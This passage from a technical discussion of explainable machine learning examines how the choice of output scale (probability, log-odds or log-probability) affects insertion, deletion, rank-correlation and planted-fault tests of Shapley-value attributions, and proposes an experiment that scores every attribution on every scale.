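The result also depends on the direction of the test. Insertion alone favours the log-odds ranking on all three scales, because $\{A,C\}$ has a higher output than $\{B,C\}$. Deletion alone favours the probability ranking on all three, because $\{A\}$ has a lower output than $\{B\}$. An increasing transformation can't change either result, but it changes the sizes of the two differences, and so can change which ranking wins when they are added. Averaging over many inputs can also make the winner depend on the scale,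 even if each input has the same winner on every scale, because log-odds give more weight to confident predictions and probability gives more weight to uncertain ones.

### Scoring every attribution on every scale

A fairer experiment would fill in the whole table instead of one row. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose one model, one removal technique, one background and one index, and keep them fixed.
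2. Run the model on a large set of coalitions for each input and save all its class scores.
3. Compute attributions in probability, log-odds and log-probability from these saved scores.
4. Score each attribution on each scale, using coalitions that played no part in computing the attributions.
5. Report the results separately for confident and uncertain predictions.

Testing attributions on several output scales takes no more runs of the model than testing on one, because every output is computed from the same class scores. For heatmaps, the experimenter should also equalize total brightness. If an attribution does better on its own scale, that is only weak evidence that its output is the better one to explain. The evidence would be stronger if log-odds attributions also predicted probabilities better than probability attributions did, as in the linear fit above.

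Some tests nearly avoid the problem. Park and colleagues score attributions by rank correlation, which doesn't change if we replace probability with log-odds or log-probability. In their experiments it can change slightly, because they average the outputs of five networks before ranking them. On this kind of test, the two attributions for the three-feature model tie, each with a rank correlation of 0.97. If we predict each coalition's output by adding up Shapley values, the log-odds attributions put $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ in the wrong order, and the probability attributions do the same with $\{A,C\}$ and $\{B,C\}$. Both put all other pairs with different outputs in the right order.

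Rank correlation gives a trivial difference between two coalitions the same weight as a large one. If every coalition has a probability above 0.999, the test still ranks them and may be ranking noise.

Another option is to count how many features we must remove before the predicted class changes. With two classes, that number is the same whether we measure the output as probability or log-odds. But the class changes where the probability crosses 0.5, and probability attributions put most of their weight there. Kumar and Chandran's simulations of yes-or-no decisions suggest that the test may therefore still favour probability attributions.

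Tests with a planted fault avoid the choice of scale. The experimenter corrupts one feature, as Covert and colleagues did with the bank data, and checks whether the attribution singles it out. Running such a test with each output would show which output is best for finding faults, although that output may still be a poor choice for explaining a decision to an applicant.
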